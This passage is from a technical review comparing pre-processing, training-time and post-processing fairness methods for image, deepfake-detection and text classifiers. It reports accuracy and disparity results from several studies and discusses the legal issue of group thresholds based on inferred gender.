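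Yang and colleagues judge that Bias Mimicking best balanced accuracy and fairness. For each class, it subsamples the data so that the other classes have the same mix of groups as that class. Its training and prediction procedure then accounts for these different mixes. The researchers acknowledge that the method combines pre-processing with training-time mitigation, so its success cannot be credited to pre-processing alone. It left a gap of 24.7 points on CelebA, five times as large as undersampling's, so the judgment depends on how much weight one gives to accuracy.

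### Merging a second output into the network

Lohaus and colleagues tested group thresholds on images. Their networks trained with a demographic parity penalty separated the groups more clearly in their internal representations, which suggested that the networks treated the groups differently, much as group thresholds do. Lohaus and colleagues therefore built a network that explicitly treats the groups differently.

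They trained a 50-layer network, ResNet-50, with two outputs. One output, f(x), predicts the label, and the other, g(x), predicts the group and is usually close to 0 or 1. After training, they add the two together:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁ · g(x) + a₂

The network gives a positive decision when F(x) is above zero. Suppose g is 1 for men and 0 for women, a₁ is −0.8 and a₂ is 0.3. A man then needs an f above 0.5 and a woman needs one above −0.3, so each group effectively has its own threshold. The sum becomes a single new final layer, as in the version Delaney and colleagues later used, and the finished network does not need anyone's group as an input.

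Lohaus and colleagues chose a₁ and a₂ by trying many pairs on held-out data and keeping the most accurate pair within the permitted disparity. They compared this method with a training-time penalty, with massaging, and with thresholds that use each person's true gender. The models predicted eight CelebA labels, such as eyeglasses and black hair. For each label, they reported the most accurate model whose disparity was at most half that of an ordinary network, then repeated the comparison with a limit of one-fifth.

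| Method | Labels within half the disparity | Average accuracy on the five labels all methods managed | Labels within one-fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, true gender | 8 of 8 | 85.6% | 8 of 8 |
| Merged outputs | 8 of 8 | 85.4% | 8 of 8 |
| Massaging | 8 of 8 | 85.1% | 4 of 8 |
| Training-time penalty | 5 of 8 | 84.7% | 1 of 8 |

This is a rare comparison of all three stages on images with the same kind of network and the same limit on disparity. The four methods were within a point of each other in accuracy, and the training-time penalty was the least accurate. Demographic parity did not put the penalty at an unusual disadvantage, because this criterion leaves a gap to penalize even when a network fits every label.

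The penalty's slightly lower accuracy may come partly from how coarsely its strength was tuned. Lohaus and colleagues trained 12 networks with different penalty strengths, so the most accurate one within the disparity limit may have reduced disparity more than necessary. Thresholds could be set closer to the limit because trying a new setting took no extra training. This is a practical advantage, but a penalty tuned as finely might not lose more accuracy than thresholds.

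The merged network also reproduced the penalized networks' decisions. When predicting which people the dataset labels as attractive, it disagreed with a penalized network about as often as two penalized networks with different random seeds disagreed with each other. Conversely, subtracting a multiple of g(x) from a penalized network's output recovered an ordinary network's decisions about as accurately as retraining did. Cruz and Hardt's unprocessing gave a similar result on tabular data.

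### The legal problem with an inferred group

US law distinguishes between disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their group) and disparate impact (harming a group through a practice that looks neutral). A 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, even to correct an inequality. Setting a separate threshold for each group in hiring does this. Many researchers have assumed that training-time methods avoid the problem when the finished model does not receive the group as an input.

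Lohaus and colleagues dispute this. They argue that a system can treat people differently based on a group it infers from a photograph, and that the merged network does so by design, because it changes the cutoff according to the inferred group. Courts can also infer disparate treatment from an employer's systematic behavior, so a penalized network that makes nearly the same decisions should be open to the same objection.

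To estimate how many people this affects, they replaced each person's g(x) with the typical value for the other gender and checked whether the decision changed. For the fairest networks predicting attractiveness, up to 30% of decisions changed, compared with about 7% when they retrained a network with a new random seed. The share reached 35% with massaging and a smaller network. Few decisions changed when the fairness method had reduced the disparity only slightly, so they could not tell whether disparate treatment had occurred in those cases.

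Legal scholars disagree about how to apply these rules. Some consider it safest to build fairness into a system's original design, while others argue that any use of racial data to enforce fairness shows an intent to treat races differently. Lohaus and colleagues take a position in between, that the answer depends on the system and data. An employer might also argue that its labels were biased, so people with similar scores were not in similar situations. European law allows more freedom to correct indirect discrimination.

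The argument covers demographic parity in areas such as employment, education and housing, and Lohaus and colleagues do not claim that every fairness method behaves this way. But the argument weakens one common reason for accepting a training-time method's added drawbacks, the hope that leaving gender out of the inputs gives legal protection.

### Thresholds on 26 facial labels

Delaney and colleagues used the merged network to enforce equal opportunity as well as demographic parity. They tested it on 26 CelebA labels, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Every method they ran used the same ResNet-50 backbone and training process. On the 14 labels that have little to do with gender, the average gap in true positive rates was 16.5 points with ordinary training, 19.6 with adversarial training, 7.8 with domain-independent training and 3.2 with thresholds. They report that thresholds also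 gave higher accuracy on these labels than any other fairness method in the comparison.

The remaining labels are harder because they are related to gender or because annotators applied them inconsistently to the photographs. The table compares thresholds with two of the training-time methods.

| Method | Gender-related labels, accuracy | Gap | Inconsistent labels, accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
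| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 26.4 points | 83.0% | 21.9 points |
| Adversarial training | 86.1% | 25.0 points | 82.5% | 29.1 points |
| Domain-independent training | 85.6% | 6.5 points | 82.3% | 17.2 points |
| Merged outputs with thresholds | 85.8% | 3.9 points | 82.1% | 2.4 points |

Thresholds were fairer and slightly more accurate than domain-independent training on the gender-related labels. On the inconsistent labels, they were 0.2 points less accurate than domain-independent training, but the gap was 14.8 points smaller. Compared with ordinary training, thresholds lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on both sets of labels.

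In another test, Delaney and colleagues required every method to find at least 90% of the positive cases in both groups, the kind of minimum rate that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose instead of equality. Accuracy was 81.8% with group thresholds, 79.8% with domain-independent training, 77.6% with ordinary training and 75.2% with adversarial training. The comparison somewhat favors group thresholds, because the other methods could only meet the requirement by moving one threshold for everyone. An engineer could also set separate thresholds on a domain-independent network.

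The researchers were testing their own toolkit, but their results differ sharply from Yang and colleagues' results for post-processing. On CelebA, post-processing left gaps above 50 points when it altered the photographs and gaps averaging below 4 points when it used thresholds. The tasks were not identical, since Yang and colleagues tested only blond hair, but a ranking that leaves out thresholds is not enough to judge how well post-processing works on images.

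The merged network is also only partly post-processing. Lohaus and colleagues classify it as post-processing because the correction comes after training, but engineers have to train the second output along with the first. They therefore need access to the training procedure and to group labels, so someone who receives only a network's final scores could not use the method.

Evidence from medical imaging also gives little support to training-time methods. Zong and colleagues tested high-capacity networks in their MEDFAIR benchmark. According to Delaney and colleagues, leading training-time methods did not significantly improve outcomes over ordinary training on this benchmark. Cherepanova and colleagues' chest X-ray experiments had similar results.

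### Fine-tuning a finished network

Image classifiers often start from a large network that someone else has trained. Retraining it from scratch would take a lot of computation, but changing only its outputs makes no use of the information in its weights. *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (Savani, White and Govindarajulu, 2020) proposed intra-processing, a stage between training and post-processing that uses a new dataset to change a trained network's weights and make its decisions fairer.

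The simplest of their three methods multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1, repeats this many times and keeps the version that does best on held-out data. Another adjusts one layer at a time. The most elaborate, adversarial fine-tuning, trains a second network called a critic to estimate the bias in each small batch of examples. The classifier then minimizes its prediction loss multiplied by

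max(1, λ · (|estimated bias| − ε + δ) + 1)

where ε is the permitted bias, δ is a safety margin and λ controls the size of the penalty. When the estimated bias is below ε − δ, the multiplier is 1 and the network learns the task normally. Above that level, every prediction error counts for more, so the network can lower the total by reducing its bias as well as its errors.

Savani and colleagues scored each method by its balanced accuracy if the remaining bias was below 0.05 and gave it zero otherwise. On tabular data, their methods generally scored higher than three post-processing methods, including reject-option classification and equalized-odds post-processing. They acknowledge that this comparison was uneven because only their methods optimized the score directly. For smile recognition on CelebA, balanced accuracy averaged over three random seeds was about 91% with adversarial fine-tuning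 and 53% for both the original network and reject-option classification.

A gain of 38 points is too large to attribute to fairness alone. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, and the original network did little better, so fine-tuning must have improved its performance on the task itself. The paper also lists 98% for equalized-odds post-processing. This is hard to explain because randomly changing such poor decisions should not make them nearly perfect. The CelebA figures are therefore weak evidence about how much accuracy either stage loses.

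Savani and colleagues trained the same network with ten random seeds on each of three tabular datasets and found that bias varied about ten times as much as accuracy. Two networks can therefore be almost equally accurate but need very different amounts of correction. If each method in a comparison starts from a different network, a reduction in bias that appears to come from the method could come from the seed instead.

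### Deepfake detectors

Deepfake detectors have higher error rates for some ethnic groups than others. In *Fair-FLIP*, Szandala, Ezzeddine and colleagues (2025) compared pre-processing, training-time and post-processing methods on 190,335 face images, about half of them fake. Their base model was a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. They split the data five ways and averaged the results.

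Their own method, Fair-FLIP, changes the final layer of a trained detector. For each of the layer's inputs, it measures how much the average value differs between ethnic groups and rescales this to a number s between 0 and 1. It then changes the input's weight w to

w · (1 + α − s)

With α = 0.25, the chosen value, an input that is the same in every group gets 1.25 times its old weight, and the input that varies most across groups gets 0.25 times. Group labels are needed to measure the variation but not to classify new images.

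The table gives the ratio of the lowest group false positive rate to the highest, so 1 means all groups have the same rate. The adjusted threshold was the same for every group.

| Method | Accuracy | False positive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.52 |
| Undersampling | 76.5% | 0.67 |
| Training-time penalty | 83.8% | 0.66 |
| One adjusted threshold | 83.2% | 0.68 |
| Pruning biased weights | 84.9% | 0.69 |
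| Fair-FLIP | 87.1% | 0.67 |

All five methods reached nearly the same ratio, so their accuracies are easy to compare on this measure. Undersampling lost 10.8 points of accuracy because it discarded so many images from the larger groups. The penalty lost 3.5 points and the single threshold 4.1, a difference smaller than the typical variation between splits. Fair-FLIP lost only 0.2 points. However, undersampling improved the ratio of true positive rates the most, from 0.85 to 0.88.

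However, the training-time penalty was probably not a strong baseline. It multiplies the squared shortfall in the true positive ratio by the squared shortfall in the false positive ratio, so it is zero if either ratio reaches 1. With the ordinary network's ratios, 0.85 and 0.52, the product is only about 0.005 before weighting. A network could also reduce the penalty by improving the true positive ratio, which was already close to 1.

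Brown and Russell tested stronger training-time methods on OpenForensics, another collection of real and manipulated faces. A separate classifier estimated the gender and ethnicity used to define their 14 groups. The table shows results for Xception, the larger of their two detectors. Here, the gap is the largest difference between groups in true positive rate plus the largest difference in false positive rate.

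| Method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.9% | 20.7 points |
| Fair-FLIP | 94.9% | 19.4 points |
| Pruning biased weights | 94.7% | 18.3 points |
| Correction using face features | 95.6% | 20.3 points |
| Group thresholds | 92.7% | 60.8 points |
| Four training-time methods | 96.0% to 97.1% | 14.5 to 15.2 points |

All four training-time methods beat every post-processing method on both accuracy and the gap, which is some of the strongest evidence for the common claim. Brown and Russell's own correction was the most accurate post-processing method.

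Part of the advantage probably came from better detection in general. Training-time methods normally lower accuracy, but here they raised it by 1.1 to 2.2 points, and they raised AUC from 99.0% to between 99.3% and 99.6%. The most accurate of them uses no group labels and concentrates on the examples with the highest loss. A fair test of group thresholds would also set them on the scores of these better detectors, as Cruz and Hardt did with the most accurate model available. The closest experiment added Brown and Russell's correction to the most accurate of these detectors, which raised its accuracy from 97.1% to 97.5% and narrowed its gap from 15.2 to 13.0 points.

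Another reason the group thresholds were a poor test of post-processing is that Brown and Russell chose them to maximize worst-group accuracy, which does not require equal error rates. Worst-group accuracy nevertheless fell from 92.9% to 87.0%. Thresholds that maximized it on held-out images evidently did not do so on the test images, perhaps because some of the 14 groups were small.

The training-time methods had less of an advantage on MobileNetV3-Small, a network designed for phones. The face-feature correction raised accuracy from 92.9% to 95.8%, a larger gain than two of the four training-time methods produced, although three of the four had smaller gaps than the correction. Brown and Russell then tested both detectors on a kind of manipulation left out of training. With Xception, the correction reached 63.9% accuracy but widened the gap, while no training-time method exceeded 50.4%.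 With MobileNetV3-Small, one training-time method did best, at 67.4%. No method detected the new kind of fake reliably, as none had an AUC above 65%.

### Text classifiers

Fairness methods for text follow the same three stages. Before training, engineers can add copies of sentences with words such as "he" and "she" swapped, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They can also add a penalty while fine-tuning a language model, or adjust its decisions afterward. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for language models, calls the last group intra-processors because some of them change the model's behavior without further training. It describes them as very similar to traditional post-processing.

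Few studies appear to test all three stages on the same text model. Delaney and colleagues did so with BERT, which they used to detect hate speech on Twitter and toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset. They compared men with women on Twitter, and Christian, Muslim and other groups on Jigsaw. The gap in the table is the difference in true positive rates between groups. The thresholds depend on each person's estimated group, and they were tuned for either accuracy or F1, with a target gap of at most 5 points on held-out data.

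| Method | Twitter accuracy | Twitter F1 | Twitter gap | Jigsaw accuracy | Jigsaw F1 | Jigsaw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.8% | 40.8% | 21.4 | 75.0% | 42.1% | 7.3 |
| Data augmentation | 89.8% | 43.2% | 16.0 | 73.0% | 40.4% | 9.0 |
| Resampling | 89.5% | 38.2% | 19.1 | 70.3% | 39.1% | 9.7 |
| Parity penalty | 89.5% | 37.2% | 17.9 | 85.5% | 44.5% | 3.7 |
| Equal opportunity penalty | 89.1% | 32.0% | 13.2 | 82.2% | 41.1% | 4.6 |
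| Thresholds for accuracy | 88.5% | 34.1% | 8.5 | 89.2% | 33.7% | 2.4 |
| Thresholds for F1 | 84.7% | 44.6% | 2.1 | 85.0% | 44.4% | 3.8 |

The closest match is on Jigsaw, where the parity penalty and the thresholds for F1 left nearly the same gap. Their accuracy and F1 were also almost the same, so neither stage had a meaningful advantage. Both were more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because the original model flagged too many comments.

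On Twitter, thresholds narrowed the gap much further than any other method. Thresholds tuned for accuracy cut the gap from 21.4 to 8.5 and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. The equal opportunity penalty left a gap of 13.2 but lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so these figures alone do not show which method has the better trade-off curve. Tuning the thresholds for F1 improved F1 but lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, so here too the apparent loss depends on the metric chosen for tuning.

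Data augmentation reduced the gap by 5.4 points on Twitter without changing accuracy. On Jigsaw, however, both pre-processing methods lowered accuracy and widened the gap. Swapping words changes only the cues in the swap list, but a message can reveal someone's gender or religion in many other ways.

Thresholds worked less well on text than on CelebA. Delaney and colleagues considered whether groups are harder to infer from a short message than from a face, or whether there were too few hateful messages to measure the gap reliably. Using people's true groups instead of estimates did not consistently improve the results, which suggests that the shortage of hateful messages was the problem. Thresholds that targeted a 5-point gap on held-out data produced an 8.5-point gap on the Twitter test set, because thresholds set on few examples are unreliable, as they are for small groups elsewhere.

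BERT is also much smaller than current language models, and these experiments used it as a classifier that outputs a score. Many people now use large models through a company's service, where they can work with the inputs and outputs but cannot change the training data or weights. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) uses post-processing to obtain fair classifiers from these closed models. For models that handle both images and text, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares mainly pre-processing and training-time methods and includes only one post-processing method. One method is too few to rank a whole stage, as the difference between altered photographs and group thresholds on CelebA shows.
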